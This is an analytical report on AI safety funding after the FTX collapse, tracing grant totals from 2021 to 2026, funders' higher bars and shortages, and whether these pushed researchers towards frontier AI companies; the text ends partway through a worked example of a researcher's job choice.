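# Did the Loss of Grant Funding after FTX Push AI Safety Researchers into Frontier AI Companies?

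## The claim and the background to it

AI safety research aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it is work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended. In 2022 the field was small and depended on a handful of donors. One of the newest and largest, the Future Fund, was financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and collapsed within days when FTX went bankrupt that November. Some people in the field feared that researchers without reliable grants would take jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies building the systems they worried about. Others think these companies would have hired the same researchers anyway.

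The dispute matters mostly because working for a company might affect the research. A safety researcher employed by a company may be less free to criticise it in public, and may end up helping to make its products more powerful.

### Who paid for safety research in 2022

A person who wanted to do this work for a living had roughly three options. The first was a safety job at a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) all had safety staff, paid with money from investors, customers or a parent company.

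The second option was to work at an outside organisation, meaning a nonprofit, university group or public institute that does safety research and does not belong to a frontier company. These included the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Many depended on philanthropy, though a long grant partly protected a group from a bad year for funding. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) gives the example of an $11 million grant to CHAI in 2021 that covered five years.

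The third option was to work without an employer. Independent researchers applied for personal grants, often for a few months of work, and then applied again.

The largest philanthropic funder was Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, many of them to individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made medium and large grants to organisations. About half of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy, according to McAleese's overview, so a fall in one donor's funding could affect people who had never applied to that donor.

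### The collapse

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX in 2019. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a leading danger. In February 2022 the FTX Foundation opened the Future Fund, which operated for nine months and gave money to AI safety among other causes.

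In November the news outlet CoinDesk reported on the ties between FTX and a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and that FTX had already spent, invested, given away or promised much of the money. The staff of the Future Fund resigned on 10 November, US time. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had committed. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

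The first people affected were those who had been promised grants but not yet paid. People who had received their grants worried instead that the bankruptcy court might demand the money back. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* reports that recipients expressed this worry anonymously.

According to the same article, which cites the New York Times, FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to AI organisations, and $500 million of that went to Anthropic. Bankman-Fried's money had therefore helped to build one of the companies that people feared would hire the researchers who lost funding in his bankruptcy.

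In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, co-chief executive Karnofsky (2022) announced on 10 November that Open Philanthropy would pause most new commitments in its "longtermist" programmes, which focused on humanity's long-run future and included AI safety. He hoped the pause would last about a month. Open Philanthropy would keep its existing commitments and still expected to spend billions of dollars on these areas over the coming decades. But it would have to raise its funding bar, the quality a proposal must reach to be funded, because the same money would now have to cover applications from FTX's grantees as well.

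Karnofsky gave two further reasons for a higher bar. Open Philanthropy's capital had shrunk over the previous year, partly because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. The number of people seeking grants had also been growing, along with the rate of spending. Both would have made grants harder to get in 2023 even if FTX had stayed solvent, so its collapse does not explain every application refused after November 2022.

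### The worry as Akash put it

In the first days, people had other fears about where the stranded grantees would go. In a comment on Karnofsky's post on 11 November, Jakob argued that Open Philanthropy should temporarily spend more, as a kind of insurer of last resort. Otherwise, he thought, some people would drift away from effective altruism or retreat to less ambitious projects. James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had probably funded projects that did not deserve to continue under a higher funding bar, and suggested three-month exit grants to help people move on. Neither mentioned grantees moving to AI companies.

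A clear early statement of that fear appeared about two months later in a comment on a list of project ideas, Severin (2023), *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and "AGI labs" was the usual name for the frontier companies.) The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Building the field of AI safety* dates the post to 24 January 2023. The commenter, who signed as Akash, is very probably Akash Wasil, whose own list of project ideas Severin credits as a model. Akash wrote that the past two months or so had been especially tough for people seeking independent funding, which fits a date in late January.

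He feared that without independent funding people would be "more inclined to join AGI labs", even where that was not their best option. He added in brackets that some of the companies' safety teams were doing reasonable work. But he expected the companies to gain ever more money and prestige, which could impair people's ability to weigh their options impartially, especially if grants were hard to get.

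The rest of the comment is more optimistic. Akash's impression was that there was still a lot of money for independent alignment research, and that it remained considerably easier to get than money for most other independent non-commercial research. He compared it with doctoral programmes, many of which accept fewer than one applicant in ten. He attributed the difficulty of the previous two months partly to funders who were overwhelmed and still deciding what to do, which sounds more like a delay than a lasting shortage. He also noted that he was not a grantmaker. The comment is a well-connected observer's forecast that more people would lean towards the companies if grants became scarce. It contains no example of anyone who had done so.

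That condition came closer to being true later that year. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), by a researcher living on an LTFF grant, reported second-hand that the LTFF did not have enough money for all the grants it wanted to make. The researcher could not tell whether the shortage would last.

Several other people in the January thread described, from their own experience, the choice that worried Akash. One, who had worked at the nonprofit FAR AI for a year and a half, called independent research the default for people who wanted to stay in the field but had failed to get a full-time position. The large employers, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, could take only a few people a year. Another had been working independently in London for some months after narrowly missing out on jobs at DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture. A third felt they had lost income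 and career prospects by doing safety research, but wrote that a sense of impending doom and duty kept them from going back to mainstream machine learning.

If these three commenters are typical, Akash's forecast is flawed. He imagines people who could join a company but don't because they have a grant. The FAR AI employee and the Londoner describe people who live on grants because no company has hired them. If such people lost their grants, they would not join Anthropic. They would look for another grant, join an outside organisation if one was hiring, or leave the field. But three commenters are a small sample, and people with a standing offer from OpenAI had little reason to write about their job prospects in a forum thread.

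### Push and pull

Akash's comment mixes two forces that economists who study migration usually separate. A push is a worsening of the job or grant a person already has, such as a lapsed grant, a smaller renewal, or a six-month wait for the next decision. A pull is an improvement in the job on offer elsewhere, such as a higher salary, better colleagues, or access to models that nobody outside the company can study. The loss of the Future Fund was a push, while the growing money and prestige that Akash expected at the companies were a pull.

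A researcher with an offer from a company accepts it when the job looks better than staying put. That can happen because staying got worse, because the offer got better, or both, and the move looks the same in each case. Suppose someone would have turned down OpenAI in 2022 but accepts in 2023, after FTX's collapse ended their grant and the salary on offer doubled, and that neither change alone would have persuaded them. Their decision can't be cleanly divided into a share due to FTX and a share due to the salary, but we can still say that they would not have gone if FTX had survived.

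The causal claim depends on that last question, which is counterfactual. It compares what happened with what would have happened if FTX had not collapsed and the Future Fund had still been making grants in 2023 and 2024. This differs from comparing 2023 with 2021, when the Future Fund did not yet exist and independent researchers managed without it.

### Three versions of the claim

"The collapse pushed researchers into the companies" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another. Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier companies would have hired 40 safety researchers in 2023 and 40 more in 2024 if FTX had survived.

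The boldest version of the claim is that the funding loss raised the total number of safety researchers the companies hired, for example from 40 to 50 in each year. This would require the companies to have been short of suitable applicants or willing to create posts for good ones. Evidence for it would include vacancies that stood open before November 2022 and filled quickly afterwards, or managers who say they hired more people than planned because of who had become available. If every post already had several qualified applicants, researchers who had lost their grants would have increased the competition for posts but left the total at 40.

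The claim may instead be about **which people went**. On this reading, the companies still hire 40 a year, but former grantees now take ten of the posts that would otherwise have gone to new PhDs or to engineers from other technology firms. Testing this requires career histories rather than headcounts. One test is whether the share of new hires who had lived on grants rose after November 2022. Another is whether people who lost Future Fund money joined companies more often than similar people with grants from elsewhere. The second test is better because both groups faced the same attractive offers. However, Open Philanthropy raised its bar for everybody, so the comparison group was partly affected too, and the test will tend to understate the effect.

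Or the collapse may have changed only the **timing**, with people joining companies in 2023 instead of 2024. For example, the companies might hire 50 people in the first year and 30 in the second, reaching the same total of 80 they would have reached anyway. Hiring would rise and then dip. A larger share of former grantees than of the comparison group would have joined at first, but the gap would later close. A study that stopped at the end of 2023 would cover the rise but not the dip, so it would report an increase in the number of people joining.

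More than one version of the claim can be true at once, but they would mean very different things for the field. If the loss of funding increased the number of researchers who joined the companies, then the companies employ people who would otherwise be working outside them or have left the field. If it changed which researchers joined, that may matter more for the outside organisations than for the companies, provided that those who left were the people best placed to lead independent teams. If it changed when researchers joined, each of them did about a year less work outside the companies.

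### The case that it made no difference

The opposing view, that company hiring of safety researchers would have grown as much without the collapse, has good support. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Any rise in company hiring in 2023 follows both events, and ChatGPT's release gave the companies a clear reason to expand, because they now had a mass-market product and investors who wanted more of it. If posts were as scarce as the FAR AI employee said, the companies' budgets and plans determined the number of hires, and the collapse of a philanthropic fund had little effect on it.

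AI researchers were also moving to industry from places that had never relied on Bankman-Fried. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* describes studies that point to a sharp rise in moves from universities to companies. It cites a 2025 paper that used a model fitted to data from nearly seven million papers to estimate who was likely to leave. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to leave for industry in the following year than researchers ten years in with average citations. That ratio compares two kinds of researcher, so it cannot show how much the flow grew after 2022, but it does show that industry strongly attracted the kind of young, promising researchers that safety funders also wanted.

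Independent work also had drawbacks that long predated the collapse. Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, observes that many people strongly prefer the company of colleagues and the regularity of an organisation to working alone on a grant. This only partly supports the opposing view, because a new nonprofit would suit many of them, and new nonprofits need donors. If the loss of the Future Fund meant that fewer nonprofits started or grew, researchers who were tired of working alone had fewer teams to choose from, and the companies made up a larger share of the remaining options.

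The opposing view is strongest against the claim about how many people the companies hired. But even if a company would have hired exactly 40 people with or without the funding shock, the shock could have affected which 40 it hired by changing who applied and when. To rule that out, defenders of the opposing view would have to show that people who lost their grants joined the companies no more often, and no earlier, than comparable people who kept theirs.

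## How much grant money disappeared, and for how long

A shortage of grants could push researchers into frontier AI companies only while it lasted, and only if it affected people who could get jobs there. The shortage after FTX collapsed was uneven. It was worst in 2023 for individuals living on small grants, while some organisations had more money that year than in 2022.

### Grants from 2021 to 2026

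McAleese's overview, which draws on the funders' grant databases, counts about $32 million in Future Fund grants for AI safety between February and August 2022. Almost a sixth of that was a $5 million grant to the nonprofit Ought for its research tool Elicit. Lionel Levine at Cornell University received $1.5 million for alignment theory, and a training programme called ML Safety Scholars received $490,000. Much of the loss would therefore have reached researchers through an employer or a university. The Future Fund seems to have accepted about 4% of applications, compared with 19% and 54% in two LTFF rounds in 2021, so an individual with an ordinary proposal had better odds at the LTFF.

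The fund gave the $32 million in about six months, but the causal claim depends on how much more it would have given. At the same pace, it would have given about $64 million a year, close to Open Philanthropy's $73 million in 2022. Its giving might have slowed after an initial burst, or it might have grown. Some people in effective altruism had expected FTX money to add hundreds of millions of dollars a year across all longtermist causes.

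By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy's funding fell from $73 million in 2022 to $46 million in 2023. Over the same period, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) went from about $7 million to about $30 million, and the LTFF went from about $5 million to $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports technical AI safety grants of $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a broader total that also includes security and field-building (training and recruiting people, for example). That total was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and the funder expects it to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

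AI safety grants in millions of US dollars (a dash marks a missing or non-comparable figure):

| Year | Future Fund | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | SFF | LTFF | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | not yet open | – | – | – | about 91 |
| 2022 | 32 (to August) | 73 | 7 | 5 | 117 |
| 2023 | closed | 46 | 30 | 4 | 80 |
| 2024 | closed | 46 technical; 168 broader total | – | over 5 (planned) | – |
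| 2025 | closed | 157 technical; 351 broader total | about 35 | – | – |
| 2026 | closed | over 1,000 broader total (expected) | 20 to 40 (planned) | – | – |

The $46 million figures for Open Philanthropy in 2023 and 2024 match by coincidence. McAleese's 2023 count includes grants such as $6.9 million to Epoch, a group that tracks AI progress, while the 2024 figure covers only technical safety.

These totals leave out what companies spent on their own safety teams, which McAleese put very roughly at $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture combined. They also leave out money from universities, governments, individual donors and smaller funders. Single years can mislead because a grant that covers several years is counted in full in the year it is awarded. In the yearly totals behind McAleese's first edition, which a reader reproduced in the comments, funding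 fell from $64 million in 2019 to $20 million in 2020, then rose to $91 million in 2021. The fall from 2022 to 2023 was smaller than the fall in 2020, which was unrelated to FTX.

The sum fell by $37 million in 2023, and the loss of the Future Fund's $32 million accounts for most of that. Among the remaining funders, Open Philanthropy gave $27 million less and SFF gave $23 million more, so their changes nearly cancelled out. SFF's giving to all causes rose less steeply, from roughly $18 million in 2022 to an expected $30–42 million in 2023, so part of the increase in its AI safety funding probably came from a shift towards AI and away from other causes.

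### Promised, paid and reclaimed grants

How a Future Fund grantee fared in November 2022 depended largely on whether and when the grant had been paid. Grantees who had been promised money but not yet paid lost the whole sum unless another donor covered it. Those paid in the spring had probably spent much of the money already. Those paid in September had the money in the bank but could not count on keeping it.

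Under US bankruptcy law, the people who run a bankrupt company's estate can recover certain payments the company made to creditors in the 90 days before it filed, which for FTX reached back to mid-August. This rule stops a failing company from paying some creditors in full while others get little or nothing. The estate can also recover money the company gave away while insolvent in the two years before it filed, if the company got nothing of comparable value in return. A charitable grant can fit that description, so even the Future Fund's earliest grants were at some risk, though the latest were at the most risk.

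McAleese stops his count at 1 August because, he writes, many donations made after 11 August had to be returned. His $32 million figure may include early grants that the fund never paid in full, and it leaves out everything the fund promised in its last three months, so it could be too high or too low.

Some grantees found other donors. In the comments under Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, a researcher describes an FTX grant that fell through, which was meant to pay a salary for a fixed period of research. Another grantmaker covered part of the sum and Open Philanthropy paid the rest, partly for work already done. The researcher faced uncertainty for a while but seems to have lost little money in the end. We can't tell from one case how many others replaced their funding, but because some did, the value of broken promises overstates what grantees finally lost.

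### Open Philanthropy's pause and its higher bar

The pause that Karnofsky announced on 10 November 2022 lasted about seven weeks, but applicants waited almost twelve to hear that it was over. Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* on 30 January that the pause had stopped applying about a month earlier. Akash called this period especially tough for people seeking independent funding. Some grants still went through, mostly urgent ones that seemed very likely to clear any new bar.

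The higher bar remained after the pause ended. To set it, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by the defunct FTX funders, and divided the list into tiers. They then estimated how much they could spend each year if the available capital had to last 20 to 50 years. With a return of 5% a year after inflation, a fund can spend about 8% of its starting capital annually for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50. The staff compared their spending estimate with the cost of each tier and decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and tier five under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

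About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending over the previous 18 months would have cleared tier four, and about 70% would have cleared tier five. Karnofsky offered 55% as a reasonable single estimate, which means that nearly half the money would not have gone out under the new rules. He still expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects had lost other support. The percentages cover biosecurity and community-building as well as AI, and there is no separate figure for safety research.

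Under the rules, by Karnofsky's account, Open Philanthropy could roughly double its longtermist spending before it would be on course to use up the capital within about 20 years. It raised its funding bar partly to save money for later years, when he thought there would be more good projects to fund.

Existing grantees had some protection. Karnofsky told a commenter that he expected more discontinued grants than usual, but that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan. New organisations had less information for judging whether they would qualify, because staff defined the bar by comparison with particular past grants and did not publish the ranking. A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start nonprofits, wrote that uncertainty about future funding put off potential founders. If that was also true in AI safety, some teams would never have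 formed, and grants databases would not record that loss.

### The part that came from falling share prices

The fall in Open Philanthropy's wealth was already affecting its grants before FTX failed. In its review of 2022, Open Philanthropy reports that a stock-market decline forced it to change its plans midway through the year. It describes the effect on global health, where it gave $350 million to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned. The longtermist pause came only in November, within days of FTX's collapse.

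That order of events suggests that FTX triggered the pause. But it doesn't show how much of the higher bar was due to FTX, because Meta's shares had also lost about a quarter of their value in a single day in late October, two weeks before the announcement. Karnofsky did not say how much weight he gave each of his reasons.

The share price is a weaker explanation for later years. Open Philanthropy wrote that by early 2024 its assets had fallen "by half and then recovered half their losses", which left them at about three-quarters of their peak. Its giving across all causes rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022 and over $750 million in 2023, yet its AI safety grants fell in 2023 by McAleese's count. Since its total giving was growing, Open Philanthropy could have given more to AI safety if it had wanted to and had the staff to find projects.

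### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

The LTFF had less choice. Linchuan Zhang, one of its managers, explained in a reply to Wentworth's post on the funding shortage that the fund raised its bar for grants twice after November 2022. The first increase followed an assessment of how much money was left across the field, and the second came from worries about the LTFF's own cash.

In late August 2023 Zhang and Caleb Parikh of EA Funds, the organisation that runs the LTFF, made a public appeal for donations in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). They estimated that the LTFF should be giving away $1 million a month, even at its stricter post-FTX bar, but expected only about $700,000 in donations from individuals over the next six months. Open Philanthropy had stopped giving the LTFF a guaranteed amount and now offered two dollars for every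 dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million. With that match, the expected donations came to $2.1 million, about a third of the $6.2 million the LTFF wanted to spend, including overheads.

The appeal helped. By 13 September the LTFF had about $1.1 million in donations and firm promises, or $3.3 million with the match. It could then give out about $550,000 a month, which still left a monthly gap of $450,000. Zhang judged that the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could make good use of more.

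The unfunded applicants included the sort of people the causal claim is about. Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, wrote that the backlog came partly from participants in SERI MATS (now MATS), a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. He thought their applications to continue research begun there were urgent and better than usual. The LTFF's median AI safety grant was about $25,000, and roughly two-thirds of its money went to AI safety. At those rates, the monthly gap remaining in September was equivalent to about a dozen AI safety grants. A gap too small to notice in the field's yearly totals could therefore still leave dozens of people without an income if they found no other donor.

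FTX was only one cause of the LTFF's funding trouble. Linch and calebp attributed much of the fall in donations to the crash and the gaps it left in other organisations' budgets, but they also blamed a poor year for technology shares and cryptocurrency. The LTFF paid out $12 million in 2022 and took in $7.4 million, so it would have had to find new donors or cut back even without the crash. Open Philanthropy's support changed partly because both organisations wanted more distance from each other. One commenter, MichaelStJules, suspected that the LTFF's grants might also no longer meet Open Philanthropy's raised bar, which would make FTX an indirect cause of part of the change.

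### How money could be short while SFF grew

In the July 2023 post that described the shortage second-hand, John Wentworth wrote that alignment grantmakers had told him for years that they could not find enough promising people and projects for the money they had. He believed they now had more promising applicants than money, and concluded that grants for training newcomers made much less sense than before. His account seems hard to reconcile with a year in which SFF's AI safety grants quadrupled.

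Both can be true, because SFF mostly funded other people. Its grants in 2023 included $882,000 to Apollo Research and $325,000 to the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center. Its median AI safety grant was about $100,000, four times the LTFF's. A newcomer who needed $25,000 to finish a project gained little from these grants unless one of the organisations was hiring. One exception was Lightspeed Grants, a new programme financed mainly by Tallinn, which offered $5 million in its first round and is included in McAleese's total for SFF.

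Lightspeed received around 600 applications, and Wentworth had heard that far more of them passed the basic test of promise than it could fund. Another new scheme, the Nonlinear Network, received about 500. These totals indicate demand but not quality, and many people probably applied to both. But the field had grown from perhaps 20 full-time technical researchers at the end of 2016 to around 300 by September 2022. The Future Fund had probably added to demand by paying for projects whose staff then needed new donors. Funders would therefore have rejected more applications in 2023 even if the amount of money available had stayed the same.

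Not everyone accepted that money was the problem. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that the LTFF's public accounts showed about $2 million in the bank. Zhang replied that this was mostly due to delays in paying grants the fund had already promised. A stronger objection is that Open Philanthropy was short of grantmakers by September 2023. All of its AI teams were understaffed, and Ajeya Cotra was the only person there working mainly on technical safety grants. A staff shortage could lead to the same refusals and long waits as a lack of money, but more donations would not have fixed it.

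### The low point for technical research

Open Philanthropy's technical grants kept falling after the LTFF's crisis had eased. By one estimate, which excludes evaluations (tests of what AI models can do and how they behave), the grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023. They were projected to fall to $10.8 million in 2024, more than 80% below the 2022 level.

The final figure for 2024 was higher than projected. Open Philanthropy's chief executive reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) that the organization had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research that year. Its technical team spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for the abilities of AI agents, which leaves about $25 million, or $21 million using the later official total of $46 million. The comparison is loose because benchmarks and evaluations may not be quite the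 same category, but the actual figure was probably about twice the projection. It was still only about half the 2023 figure and little more than a third of the 2022 figure.

Excluding grants for evaluations overstates the fall in funding for safety researchers as a group, because the people who build evaluations are often safety researchers. The figure without those grants is more accurate for researchers in alignment theory or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), who would have had to change subject to benefit much from a large fund for benchmarks.

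Berger conceded that spending in 2024 had been "too slow". The two main reasons he gave were difficulty hiring qualified senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. Cotra moved to other work in 2024, and Peter Favaloro took over the portfolio late that year after a failed search for a senior outsider. Berger did not mention the loss of FTX or the price of Meta's shares in this explanation.

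Even so, the bankruptcy may have made the slump worse for researchers. If the Future Fund had survived at anything like its 2022 size, interpretability researchers whom Open Philanthropy was too busy or too sceptical to fund could have applied there. In 2024 they had SFF, a weakened LTFF and a few small new funds. On this view, FTX's collapse removed one of the few donors large enough to make up for Open Philanthropy's slow year, though it did not cause the slow year itself.

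### The recovery of 2025 and 2026

Some new money arrived as early as 2023, though little of it replaced personal grants. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, which offered salaried research posts outside the companies. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million over 2023 and 2024 for safety research at universities and nonprofits, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. The companies also became donors. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced a $10 million fund, and in December OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to academics, nonprofits and individual researchers.

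The larger change came in 2025. Early that year Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical research and set aside at least $40 million. It ended up giving $157 million to technical safety across more than 200 grants, over three times the 2024 figure. It attributes the increase to its view that, by early 2025, the main obstacles to progress were a lack of funding and talent. Since it is the field's largest donor, this is good evidence that technical researchers were still short of money when the year began.

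Other funders grew too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than double its 2024 total. Manifund, a platform launched in 2023 where individual grantmakers can decide quickly, made 234 grants worth about $6 million, or about $26,000 each on average. That is close to the LTFF's typical grant size, so Manifund had taken over part of the LTFF's old role.

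Grants became much larger in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building in August, about as much as in all of 2025. Its biggest AI safety grant so far was $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The nonprofit Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient also approved a first $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into the field, 12 days after the first conversation. It now names staff time as the main limit on its work. It is also looking for founders among the staff of frontier AI companies, and thinks many of them could do more good by starting their own projects.

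Most of the donations expected from AI company staff have yet to be made. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, worth roughly $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. The pledges are not legally binding, and much of the wealth is in shares that are hard to sell before the company goes public. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropy but says its size and timing are unclear. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 and planned to give about $1 billion across all its causes in 2026.

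### Who was short of money, and when

The collapse most clearly hurt Future Fund grantees whose grants were unpaid or could be reclaimed, and their worst months were November 2022 to early 2023. Applicants to Open Philanthropy faced a freeze that same winter and a higher bar for funding afterwards. For individuals and recent trainees who depended on the LTFF, the funding shortage was worst in the summer of 2023 and eased that September but did not end. FTX was a substantial cause of these problems, along with falling asset prices and a growing number of applicants.

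The shortage lasted longer for technical researchers outside the favoured topics, until some time in 2025. Most of their difficulty getting funding in 2024 came from Open Philanthropy's hiring problems and its doubts about the research, but FTX's collapse had left them with fewer alternatives. Organisations that SFF liked may hardly have noticed a shortage.

Small grants have recovered less than large ones. The LTFF was in a transitional period in 2026 and warned applicants of possible delays, so a newcomer seeking $25,000 could still face a long wait while Redwood planned how to spend $70 million. But those delays are a separate problem from the loss of FTX money. That loss is most plausible as a direct cause of moves to the companies between late 2022 and the end of 2023, and it becomes steadily less plausible for later moves.

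## How lost funding could change a researcher's choice of employer

After November 2022, a researcher's income could become less secure even if no funder had refused them a grant, because funders took longer to decide and organisations short of money had less to spend on new staff. This made work outside frontier AI companies less attractive, to varying degrees for different researchers. Disappointed applicants had many options besides a job at Anthropic.

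### From a higher bar to a lost income

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) raised its threshold for making grants after November 2022. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* explains that fund managers score applications from −5 to +5, and the fund makes a grant if the average score is high enough. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, then rose to 2.5, and was 2.9 by August 2023.

Linchuan Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a top university who wants six to twelve months of income for a project that excites a well-known mentor but not the fund's managers. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score just above the old threshold and a bit below 2.5, so it would probably have succeeded in October 2022 and failed in December.

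The fund's acceptance rate fell too. It accepted 50% of the applications it fully considered between January 2022 and April 2023, according to its payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate of 23.7% for the next eleven months. The higher bar can't explain the whole drop, because the number and quality of applications had also changed, and the rate had changed just as much between two rounds in 2021.

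Some applicants faced a long wait rather than a refusal. Zhang (2023) wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that the fund took a median of about one month and an average of two months to reply. Part of the delay came from the fund holding applications that met its old bar but not its new, higher one while it waited for donations or tried to interest other funders. An applicant with a job offer might have had to answer the employer before hearing from the fund.

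Researchers were also unsure whether their grants would be renewed. The LTFF paid Logan Smith, who studied the inner workings of language models, $40,000 every six months for two years. Two years of funding on those terms requires three renewals. A researcher with an 80% chance of each renewal has about a 51% chance of getting all three, and one with a 60% chance of each has about a 22% chance. A modest rise in funders' standards can therefore make two years of independent work seem too risky, even to someone whose current grant is safe.

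The shortage also reached people who had never applied for a grant, because it affected the organisations they might have joined. In the comments on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a member of the nonprofit FAR AI wrote in July 2023 that it could definitely use more money, and listed possible savings such as cheaper offices. Another commenter wrote that the Center for AI Safety was also short of funds. A third said that some organisations were not spending their FTX money because they might have to return it, so an organisation could have money in the bank and still leave a post unfilled.

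### Juniors, staff, academics and founders

Junior researchers on personal grants were the most exposed. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* (December 2024) reports that more than two-thirds of the participants in a typical MATS cohort apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). They had few alternatives, since Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants typically ranged from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical safety research.

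Staff of outside organisations had more protection. Their salaries continued until the organisation's own grant ran out, and Open Philanthropy often gave a final grant to groups it was going to stop funding. They faced a hiring freeze or uncertainty about the next grant. They also had work to show a company, so they were more likely than a recent graduate to have a job offer.

When an academic group lost a grant, a doctoral student might need to find another job even if the professor could stay. A university usually pays a professor's salary, while grants pay for students, junior researchers and computing. For example, the LTFF gave David Krueger's group at Cambridge $200,000 for computing and researchers' stipends, according to Linch and calebp's appeal for donations. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023), an April Reuters story reposted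 by Awesome Capital, reports that some researchers at top universities had lost promised FTX money and that others were trying to repay theirs before a court could order it.

Would-be founders needed the most money because they had to pay several people. In 2023 an evaluator for Lightspeed Grants found $15–20 million in applications that met the evaluator's standard from earlier rounds at other funds, but expected the programme to give out only $5–10 million. Founders usually need experience and their own research plan, which also appeal to companies. When a founder gave up, the people they would have hired also lost a possible job.

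The people most exposed to the funding shortage were often juniors, who had less chance of getting a company job. This weakens the claim that the shortage pushed them into frontier AI companies. The claim is more plausible for experienced staff and founders, though fewer of them lost their whole income.

### The ways out

Someone whose grant fell through, or whose employer stopped hiring, had at least these options:

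- Apply to another funder, or carry on unpaid in the meantime.
- Join an outside organisation that was still hiring.
- Take a safety post at a frontier AI company.
- Take a capabilities post at a frontier company, which means working to make its models more powerful.
- Take other software work, perhaps in order to donate part of the salary (effective altruists call this "earning to give").
- Start a PhD, which pays little but usually lasts for several years.
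- Work for a government, for example at what became the UK AI Security Institute.
- Start a new organisation, if a donor would pay for it.
- Leave the field.

Only two of these lead to a frontier company, one of them to its safety team. A count of safety hires would miss people who went into capabilities work, arguably the most worrying outcome for the field. In the LTFF's question session, a manager advised rejected applicants to continue without the fund's money if they still believed in their project, or to consider earning to give. The manager also asked them not to work on capabilities at a company building ever larger models, but admitted being far from certain that such work brings disaster closer.

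*A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, a post from August 2023, describes how one researcher reconsidered their plans after failing to get a grant. The researcher had overestimated the chance of getting the grant and started the project before the money was approved. For about six months, the researcher had been asking people whether to do alignment research or earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job to fund other people's work. None of them had said that the field was short of money. The post concludes that, if the shortage lasted, the researcher would probably do more good by earning to give than by full-time alignment research. This is good evidence that lost funding could push people out of safety research, but the researcher did not mention joining a company safety team.

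The first option on the list has improved since then. The Alignment Project, an international fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute, has raised £27 million and announced its first awards, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave $7.5 million of that (*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*), so a researcher can now be funded partly by a frontier company without working there.

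### A worked example

Suppose a company offers a researcher a job that pays $300,000 a year. The researcher could instead apply for a grant that pays $80,000. They would get the grant with probability *q* and otherwise take an ordinary job that pays $60,000. The researcher also values a year of independent work at *I*, which covers the pleasure of choosing their own questions and the extra good the research might do. The company wants an answer before the funder decides.

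Turning the offer down is worth, on average,

*q*(80 + *I*) + (1 − *q*)60.

The two paths are equally good when this equals 300, which happens at

*I* = (300 − (1 − *q*)60)/*q* − 80.

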